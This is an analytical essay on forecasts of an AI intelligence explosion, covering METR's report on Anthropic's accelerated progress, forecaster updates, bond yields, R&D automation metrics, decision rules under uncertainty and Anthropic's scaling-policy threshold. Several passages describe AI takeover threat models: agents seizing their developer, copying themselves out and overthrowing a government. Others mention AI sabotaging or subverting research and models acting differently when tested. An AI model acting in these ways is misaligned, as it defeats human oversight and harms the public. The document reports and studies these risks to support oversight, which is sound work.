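METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled changed some forecasts within days. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. The three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other.

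On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They named the METR report as their biggest reason.

They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI had automated gave late 2027, and its employees' estimates of how much AI helped their own work gave mid-2028.

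The group also ran its existing simulation and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large had a chance of less than 4% in the model, so the February date comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just made a poor prediction. The date moved later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because those runs were accelerating less steeply. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. METR had warned in January that an earlier version was highly sensitive to an assumption about future growth in time horizons that had little data behind it.

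Other forecasters were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had made most of the evidence available months earlier. Three weeks after the report, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) recorded a wider disagreement. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

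### What changed in Christiano's view

Christiano was long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He described the risk of an AI takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and put it well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

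Christiano's timelines have changed the most, while the dangers he describes are much the same as before. In an earlier Patel interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, his timelines were a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described almost the same world in 2016.

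The new forecast is compatible with his argument that weaker AI will transform the world first, because a fast feedback loop could pass through every intermediate level in a few months. The one-in-three figure is for superintelligence within a year, whereas the figure he once gave for a sudden takeoff was for how abrupt a takeoff would be, whenever it came.

The forecast fits less easily with Christiano's *definition* of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, far above today's rate. If superintelligence arrived within a year and output doubled the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition. It could still be slow if the time needed to build factories and power stations limited economic growth for several years.

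### Forecasts of one dominant actor

Nearly all these forecasts are about speed. A superhuman AI researcher could exist at one company or at five. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether an explosion would happen, not about who would control the result.

Christiano's takeover estimate comes closer to a forecast of dominance. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises one of his scenarios, in which a group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over internet infrastructure and overthrow the American government. This would produce a singleton only if the copies kept acting together and overcame every other country.

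The same experts give reasons to doubt that a company or government would keep its lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Christiano also fears theft during the intelligence explosion. Concentration of power came up in only six of the interviews by Field and colleagues, who report no probabilities for it.

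Explicit probabilities of a single winner are rare, and the best known are old. Hanson and Yudkowsky gave theirs in 2008, and Kokotajlo gave his in 2019.

This gap matters more than the disagreement about speed. If the chance of an intelligence explosion is between 20% and 50%, and the chance that an explosion leaves one lasting winner is between 5% and 50%, the probability of the whole scenario is between 1% and 25%. The highest estimate is then 25 times the lowest. Settling the question of speed would reduce that ratio to 10, while settling the question of a winner would reduce it to 2.5.

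### Interest rates as a forecast

Bond prices also reflect investors' forecasts. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that investors' expectations about AI should affect real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that the effect should reach even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

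A simplified version of the standard formula is

r = ρ + γ · g + p

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and p is the yearly risk of extinction. γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and g is 2%, the real rate is 3% with no risk of extinction. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five percentage points.

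A small chance of either outcome has a much smaller effect on bond yields. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within ten years they will be dead, or so rich that a bond's payout hardly matters to them. They would pay at most 10% less for a ten-year bond, which would raise its yield by only about one percentage point.

Low interest rates used to be evidence against transformative AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% as evidence that investors did not expect it. The paper also cited the one-year rate, which is much weaker evidence because a one-year loan ends long before 2043.

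Rates have since risen a good deal. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that American 30-year real yields were around 3%, close to an 18-year high. The ten-year real yield was 2.95% in early December, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in ten-year rates between February and September was in real rates, so fear of inflation was not the main cause.

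If AI expectations alone had raised the 30-year rate from 1.6% to 3%, the increase would correspond to roughly a one in three chance that AI makes the bond's payout worthless to its owner. But the increase has more ordinary explanations. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if no lender expects an intelligence explosion, and Robertson reports that large technology companies had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, about twice as much as in all of 2025. The American government was also running a deficit of about 6% of national output, and central banks had stopped buying bonds.

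Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, not AI, for high long-term yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November as investors worried about stricter rules for data centres, but long-term yields barely moved. Brooks argues that yields should have fallen if AI had been pushing them up. This test covers only one week, during which METR also published its report. Investors who expected faster progress because of the report might have pushed yields up.

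The theory also faces objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings more of what people already buy, extra money later will matter less to them. If it brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them. Fear of extinction may not discourage saving, because savings are useful only if people survive, and they may plan for that case. An investor who correctly bets on extinction also can't collect, which weakens the incentive to correct a wrong price.

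Even if the theory were right, real interest rates would be little help in predicting dominance, because explosive growth would raise them whether there was one winner or many. Share prices seem more promising, although the 2023 paper notes that they depend on too many things at once. For example, a company likely to dominate its market would be worth more, unless investors expected a government to seize its profits. The rise in real rates has weakened an argument against transformative AI, but it is poor evidence for a hard takeoff.

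### How much weight to give expert judgement

When several experts change their minds together, the evidence may be weaker than it looks. If five people each have independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 243, but if all five are relying on the same report, it is still 3. Many of the November forecasts rely on the METR report, and some forecasters also influence one another. Häggström, for example, shortened his timelines further after hearing Christiano.

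*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes Patel's change of mind. He had argued for a year and a half that models' limited ability to learn made them less useful at work, but by November he expected superintelligence by 2030. A sceptic's change of mind is more informative than a believer's growing confidence, but it too is not a separate measurement of how fast AI is improving.

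Forecasts have changed a lot in short periods. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe two large surveys of AI researchers conducted a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Framing a question differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

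Specialists have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027 and made predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. By November, the group calculated that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The two results are compatible because the first covers progress in 2025 and the second covers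 AI's later contribution to the pace of research.

One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues made a fairly accurate forecast with a simpler method. The researcher assumed that time horizons would double every four months and guessed that a 40-hour horizon was about five doublings away, which implied a date of spring 2027. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week in November 2026. This result supports extrapolating the trend in time horizons, but it does not test whether AI research will become self-accelerating or whether one developer will dominate.

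## How early the evidence could settle the question

Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, but outsiders didn't learn by how much until November 2026. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because METR needed about a year of scores to detect a change in the trend. With the same delay, a takeoff lasting months could be over before outsiders learned how fast it was.

### What companies could measure

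AI companies would see most of the evidence first. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for them to track. Five come from experiments:

- how well AI does research tasks
- how AI alone compares with people and with mixed teams
- whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI that tried to sabotage research
- how often models misbehave in tests
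- how much less computing power a given score takes each year

Two of the nine measures come from staff surveys, about AI's effect on productivity and its role in major decisions such as launching a training run. Three are ongoing records of how researchers spend their time, how many defects are found in AI-produced work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The other four cover the organisation's research staff, how it divides its computing power, what share of research spending goes on computing power, and which actions AI may take without human approval.

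Several of these metrics concern whether people can still oversee the research. Among those that bear on speed, the comparison between human-AI teams and AI alone could be especially useful. If the mixed teams do better, people are still contributing. Once adding people no longer helps, a company can expand its research workforce as fast as it can run more copies of its AI. But the result depends on the tasks, because long, vague projects favour mixed teams and well-defined ones favour AI alone.

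Other metrics are easier to collect but also easier to misread. A company already knows what share of its research budget goes on computing power, but that share also rises when chips become more expensive. The number of researchers could be misleading too. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company might keep hiring until AI can do the last task that needs a person, and a fall in staff would then come too late to be a warning.

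Improvements in efficiency can also have several causes. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with thirty times the computing power. A company that trained larger models would therefore have measured a fourfold gain without any new idea.

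Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened, and that automating a final bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Raising AI's share from zero to 50% doubles the pace of research, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%, which takes the pace from 50 times the original to 100 times. A survey accurate to within two percentage points would easily detect the first change but could miss the second.

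Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% were the leading company to fire all its technical staff. An earlier milestone, "adequacy", is the point at which AI could make any progress at all without people. Companies are unlikely to fire their researchers to test this, but one could let AI run a project alone for a month and compare the results with those of a similar project that has staff.

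### What each observation would test

Each observation in the table would support one of the scenario's four claims, but it could also occur in other futures. One alternative is a shared takeoff, in which several developers reach far superhuman AI at about the same time.

| Observation | Claim it tests | Rival trajectory that also predicts it | How late it would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of AI research | Self-improvement runs away | Gradual takeoff in which each gain leads to a smaller one | Already visible in 2026 |
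| Adding people no longer improves AI's research | Self-improvement runs away | Gradual takeoff limited by a shortage of chips | Around full automation |
| Doubling times keep falling at fixed compute | Self-improvement runs away | A burst of easy gains that soon runs out | After three or more doublings |
| Generation time keeps shrinking | Self-improvement runs away | Steady progress, released in smaller steps | After three or four generations |
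| The lead in effective compute keeps widening | The leader pulls away | Slow takeoff in which one developer buys more chips | After several releases by the nearest rival |
| The leader stops releasing its best models | The leader pulls away | Shared takeoff in which all developers save chips or fear misuse | Early, but months pass before a halt looks different from a delay |
| The leader's AI defeats strong, active defences in tests | The lead brings control | Shared takeoff in which rivals' AI can do the same | Before a takeover, if testers are quick enough |
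| Physical technology advances by several years in one | The lead brings control | Shared takeoff | After AI has automated most research |
| Rival states give in to the leader's demands | The lead brings control | Ordinary pressure from a richer country | Too late to prevent control |
| Every challenge to the leader fails for decades | Control lasts | Long dominance that eventually ends | Decades after the takeover |

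Evidence that could appear early would also fit many other futures. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, as a company trying to get far ahead of its rivals might do. By November, it had released the model with the highest public score on the Epoch index. A single withheld model is therefore weak evidence, but a leading company that withheld several generations in a row would be more worrying.

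A shorter generation time is evidence of faster feedback only if each generation still improves capability by about as much as before. A company that used to gain 12 points on a capability index every six months could instead release a 6-point improvement every three months, which would halve its generation time without changing its rate of improvement.

How fast physical technology improves would help to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff speed once AI does all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year. The research metrics would rise in either case, but only a fast takeoff would bring a sudden jump in battery technology. By the time that jump appeared, the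 leader might already have much of the technology it needed for control.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Falling doubling times at fixed compute are the most direct sign of runaway feedback. Suppose software efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time. With steady growth, three doublings take 36 months. If each doubling takes 6.7% less time than the one before, three take about 33.6 months. If each takes 29% less, three take about 26.5 months. Both rates of acceleration are consistent with the same returns to research effort.

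The slower acceleration would be easy to miss. After 33.6 months, steady growth would have produced 2.8 doublings instead of three, so efficiency would differ by only about 15%. Measurement errors can be much larger. Cotra's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 3.6 doublings wide, 18 times the gap of 0.2 doublings. This is an extreme case, and a trend through many models is more accurate than one model's score, but measurement error could still hide a gap that small.

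The faster acceleration should be visible, because after 26.5 months efficiency would be about 73% higher than under steady growth. But by then the model's asymptote, the date at which its equations reach infinity, would be only about 14.5 months away. Efficiency would double five more times in the following 12 months, compared with once in the first 12. Real growth would fall behind the equations before the asymptote, but a hard takeoff could happen first.

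Waiting for more data would use up much of the remaining time. A fourth doubling would leave about 10 months before the asymptote, and a fifth would leave about seven. The slower acceleration is harder to detect but less urgent, because its asymptote would still be 12 years away after three doublings.

Yearly reports would lengthen the delay. With the faster acceleration, the first three would show 1, about 1.5 and 3.5 doublings. Someone might dismiss the second figure as noise, and the third would arrive five months before the asymptote. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time and looking for breaks in the trends.

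Growth across an industry can also seem to accelerate when no company's growth has sped up. Todd found this pattern in the combined revenue of AI companies. Suppose one company earns $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined rate will eventually level off near tenfold. A chart of the best benchmark score from any company can mislead in the same way when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, so researchers should also check each company's trend separately.

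### How much one observation should change an estimate

A single observation may prove little. Suppose someone gives the whole scenario a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that doubling times fell over the past year. Suppose also that this observation had an 80% chance if the scenario is true and a 50% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15%.

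Ten independent observations of the same strength would raise the probability from 10% to about 92%. But most of the available measurements are not independent. One strong new model can give its developer a higher capability index, a longer time horizon, more code from its staff and more revenue. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all four would count the same model four times.

The likelihood ratio for a second observation should use its probability *given the first*. Suppose that once the capability index has risen, a longer time horizon is 95% likely if the scenario is true and 90% likely otherwise. The second ratio is then 1.06, which raises the probability of the scenario from 15.1% to 15.8%. Multiplying by 1.6 again would wrongly give 22%. Evidence about a different claim, such as whether the second-placed company has also sped up, would probably add more than another measure of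 the leader's models.

Failing to see something can also be evidence. If doubling times did not fall, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.5, which lowers the 10% estimate to about 4%. This assumes that the person would have heard about a fall. If companies publish a fall only 30% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 9%. If a company heading for dominance publishes a fall 20% of the time and other companies do so 50% of the time, hearing nothing *raises* the estimate to about 11%.

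### Why the evidence may be missing

AI companies have become more secretive about development in some respects. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for the main part of training, although European law requires some disclosure. To avoid government intervention, a company might also understate how much of its research it has automated. Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' guesses from indirect signals to be far less reliable than companies' own monitoring.

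METR got past much of this secrecy at Anthropic, but its readers could not see most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need these to judge whether the speed-up can continue.

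Even publishing everything might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Publishing it might help rivals keep up, making a single winner less likely, but it might also speed up the whole industry. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the material would help a competitor.

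Letting someone read the full report in confidence could avoid part of this problem. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused a week later. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Even if Anthropic agrees, the committee will get the evidence five weeks after METR published its conclusions.

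METR also depends on the companies it assesses. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its criticism of redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator with a legal right to the data would not face this risk.

Delays in reporting can hide evidence even when a company isn't trying to keep it secret. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its review on 5 November. It agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then nearly four months had passed since 15 July, about as long as time horizons take to double.

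During those months, readers of the report's public version could not know how close the company thought it was to the threshold. That version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, but Brinsa quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Companies can also look for the wrong event. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report in May, it criticized the argument for, among other things, overlooking a possible large acceleration before full automation. A company that watches only for AI able to replace its researchers could miss the months in which AI makes those researchers several times as productive.

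Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. This would protect trade secrets and could reveal that AI research was speeding up, but industry totals would not show whether one company was getting ahead of the others. If one of four equally large companies doubled its use of AI researchers while the others kept theirs constant, the total would rise by 25%, the same as if all four had increased theirs by 25%. A government concerned about dominance would need separate figures for each company.

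Tests of the models themselves may also mislead, because some models behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no event would bring people to agree that human-level AI was close until it was very close or had already arrived. He based the fire alarm comparison on a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

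A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AI. He thought people would explain away each new achievement, and few would say in advance which achievement would change their minds. He also doubted that experts would know when a breakthrough was near. Enrico Fermi, for example, thought in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was probably impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

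METR's November report came closer to a fire alarm than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. Several prominent forecasters moved their forecasts earlier within two weeks, and Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz had not expected so many people to be surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

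People may have reacted to METR's report because they were waiting for a trusted outsider to confirm what the company had already said, which is close to what a fire alarm does. But the report also contained new evidence, including scores for unreleased models, so we can't tell from the reaction how much the source mattered.

Discussing rapid AI progress has also become more respectable. In 2025, a PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raised recursive self-improvement risked ridicule. By late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had publicly asked companies to slow down, and a parliamentary committee was demanding evidence about AI systems helping to improve themselves.

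But Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better in one respect. People leave the building when a fire alarm rings, whereas in November people who had read the same report still disagreed about whether there was an emergency. Mowshowitz's survey of the reactions has a section on changed forecasts, followed by one headed "There Are Many Skeptics".

A threshold agreed on beforehand might work more like an alarm. Anthropic's policy sets one at AI progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The company can meet it by either observing or expecting such progress, so it need not wait for a full year of data. Although the threshold was written in advance, it still left room for disagreement about whether the company had reached it. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra judged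 from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Kinniment and colleagues put the longest measured time horizon at about one working week in November 2026, and Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach three weeks around May 2027, though a model with that horizon would still fail half of three-week projects.

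Both triggers concern the speed of AI progress, and neither would show that one developer was widening its lead over the others. A trigger for that would require two or more companies to share scores for their best internal models, on the same tests and at about the same time, and the leading company would have the strongest reason to refuse.

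## Deciding before the evidence is in

Governments and AI companies have to decide whether to take precautions against a hard takeoff before they have proof of one, because proof may come too late for precautions to work. Precautions have drawbacks even if the danger was never real.

### The cost of waiting for proof

Suppose the scenario has probability p and would cause a loss L. Precautions cost C and avert a share e of the loss. If the scenario is true, someone who waits for proof has a chance q of getting it in time and, if they get it, takes the same precautions with the same effect. There are no false alarms, so someone who waits takes precautions only if the scenario is true.

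Acting now has an expected cost of C + p(1 − e)L, which is the price of the precautions plus the losses they fail to prevent. Waiting has an expected cost of p[q(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − q)L]. Waiting is therefore better only if

C(1 − pq) > p(1 − q)eL

The left side is the average saving from waiting, since someone who waits takes precautions only if the scenario is true and proof arrives. The right side is the average loss from proof that comes too late.

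For example, let p = 0.1, L = 100, e = 0.5 and C = 2. If q is 0.9, the left side is 1.82 and the right side is 0.5, so waiting is better. If q is 0.3, the left side is 1.94 and the right side is 3.5, so acting is better. The answer changes at q = 0.625.

People who disagree about p can use the same formula. If q is 0.3, meaning that proof would come in time three times out of ten, acting now is better for anyone who gives the scenario more than about a 5.6% chance. If q is 0.9, that threshold rises to about 29%. The forecasts of an intelligence explosion and of a lasting winner implied a probability between 1% and 25% for the whole scenario. Everyone in that range should wait if q is 0.9, but those above about 5.6% should act now if q is 0.3. Evidence about q can therefore matter as much as evidence about p. Anthropic's progress had been faster for about a year before outsiders learned by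 how much, which is a reason to doubt that q is close to 0.9.

The table shows how the expected costs change under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Proof arrives in time 90% of the time | 7.00 | 5.68 |
| Proof arrives in time 30% of the time | 7.00 | 8.56 |
| 90%, but late precautions avert only a fifth of the loss | 7.00 | 8.38 |
| 30%, but precautions cannot be undone and cost 3 more if the scenario is false | 9.70 | 8.56 |

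The third row matters because precautions would probably work less well once a takeoff was under way. For example, a country that would have signed a treaty in January may refuse in June if it expects to win by August. False alarms also increase the expected loss from waiting, by 0.36 if misleading evidence would prompt precautions in 20% of the cases where the scenario is false.

### Choices that cannot be undone

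The last row of the table illustrates a problem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They asked when a society should develop a wild area, given that it may later learn more about its value.

Suppose a government can fell a forest for a gain of 10 now or 9 next year. Keeping the forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. That is 8 on average, so felling it now looks better. But if the government will learn the true value within a year, it can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 16 or fell it for 9 if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth 12.5 on average. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open *option value*, and felling the forest now destroys it.

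A lasting singleton is like the felled forest, because nobody could reverse it after learning that it was a mistake. Option value is therefore a reason to act early, even if acting only delays a takeoff while people learn more.

But precautions can also be irreversible. A world authority with the power to shut down any AI project might be impossible to dissolve if the danger proved imaginary. In the example, an extra loss of 3 for being stuck with unnecessary precautions is enough to make waiting better, even though proof would usually come too late.

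A government can stop a reversible precaution, such as an inspection programme, if the evidence turns against the scenario. This could happen early, because the scenario is easier to refute than to establish. The programme's expected cost is therefore lower than the cost of running it in full.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that very fast progress would force societies to make many decisions of this kind in quick succession, such as who may claim resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. It also argues that some opportunities to influence the outcome would close before superintelligent advisers could help, so societies could not leave all of these decisions until then.

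### Racing, pre-emptive attack and acting alone

The formula assumes that precautions do no harm beyond their cost. But a government that expects one AI to dominate the world has a motive to make sure it controls that AI, or to stop a rival's project by force. If such a policy costs 2, like the precautions in the example, but also brings a 4% chance of a war that causes a loss of 100, its expected loss is 6. Even if q is only 0.3, acting now has an expected loss of 11, compared with 8.68 for waiting.

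The risk of war also weakens the argument that permanent domination would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it justifies any precaution. The same reasoning counts against any precaution that slightly raises the chance of a comparable disaster.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence should expect such a race to be extremely dangerous. Those assumptions, which they do not defend, are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would require a very sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual one, and a way around nuclear deterrence.

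Under these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or believed they could win the race themselves.

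The project would also endanger the country that built it. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could defeat its builders if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, the states would face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

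A government that believes it could gain lasting control of the world may value racing alone very highly. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers (war, loss of control and concentrated power at home) are reasons to value it much less. They propose a treaty with inspections. They expect inspectors to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would be distinctive and separate from the rest of the economy. This has become less convincing since 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI now do AI research with models much like the ones they sell. Inspectors would therefore also need to know how a company uses its models.

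Fear of the scenario could cause a war even if the scenario is impossible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. But they argue that foreign governments might attack to stop it from gaining one if they feared the United States would use it to end their independence. Knowing that private companies build the technology might not reassure them. Chinese military researchers, for example, linked Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go to American state power.

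Patell and Guest explore how the United States could show that it would not use AI in this way. A promise alone is hard to believe, because a government could make it in bad faith and break it once it had overwhelming power, when it would face little punishment. Intentions may also change when leaders are replaced or when domination becomes possible. More convincing measures would make aggression harder, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles that guide an AI's behaviour. The stronger technical guarantees that Patell and Guest discuss depend partly on technology that does not exist yet.

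But restraint may not have to be completely convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. The rival would put its overall chance of being destroyed this way at 12.5%. If restraint cut the last of those three probabilities to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be too low to justify starting a war. The United States showed similar restraint during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

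The danger of a false belief also grows with the number of parties who can act on it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any one of several well-meaning parties can take a step that affects everyone, the party that most overestimates the step's value is likely to take it.

Suppose five governments each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must sabotage a foreign AI project. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If they agreed to act only when at least three favoured it, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall below 1%. A vote offers much less protection if all five governments rely on the same misleading report. Voting also requires rivals to share secret intelligence and trust one another's judgement, which is unlikely during a race.

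### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Another way to avoid hasty decisions is to agree in advance which evidence will lead to which response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated AI research. The company would reach it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also reach it through "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the baseline rate.

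The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over three or more generations of models, whichever is faster. Automation must plausibly be a major cause of the acceleration, and the acceleration must seem likely to grow if the trend continues.

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold.

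A 2024 version of the policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, also allowed for projected progress, but its baseline was the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The present threshold is probably harder to reach, because its baseline is the fastest sustained pace, which is at least as fast as the average.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, although SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

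One difficulty was working out how much of the speed-up came from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the 2025 acceleration, but believed that AI had become a key reason the faster trends continued. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, still found it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research after METR published its findings.

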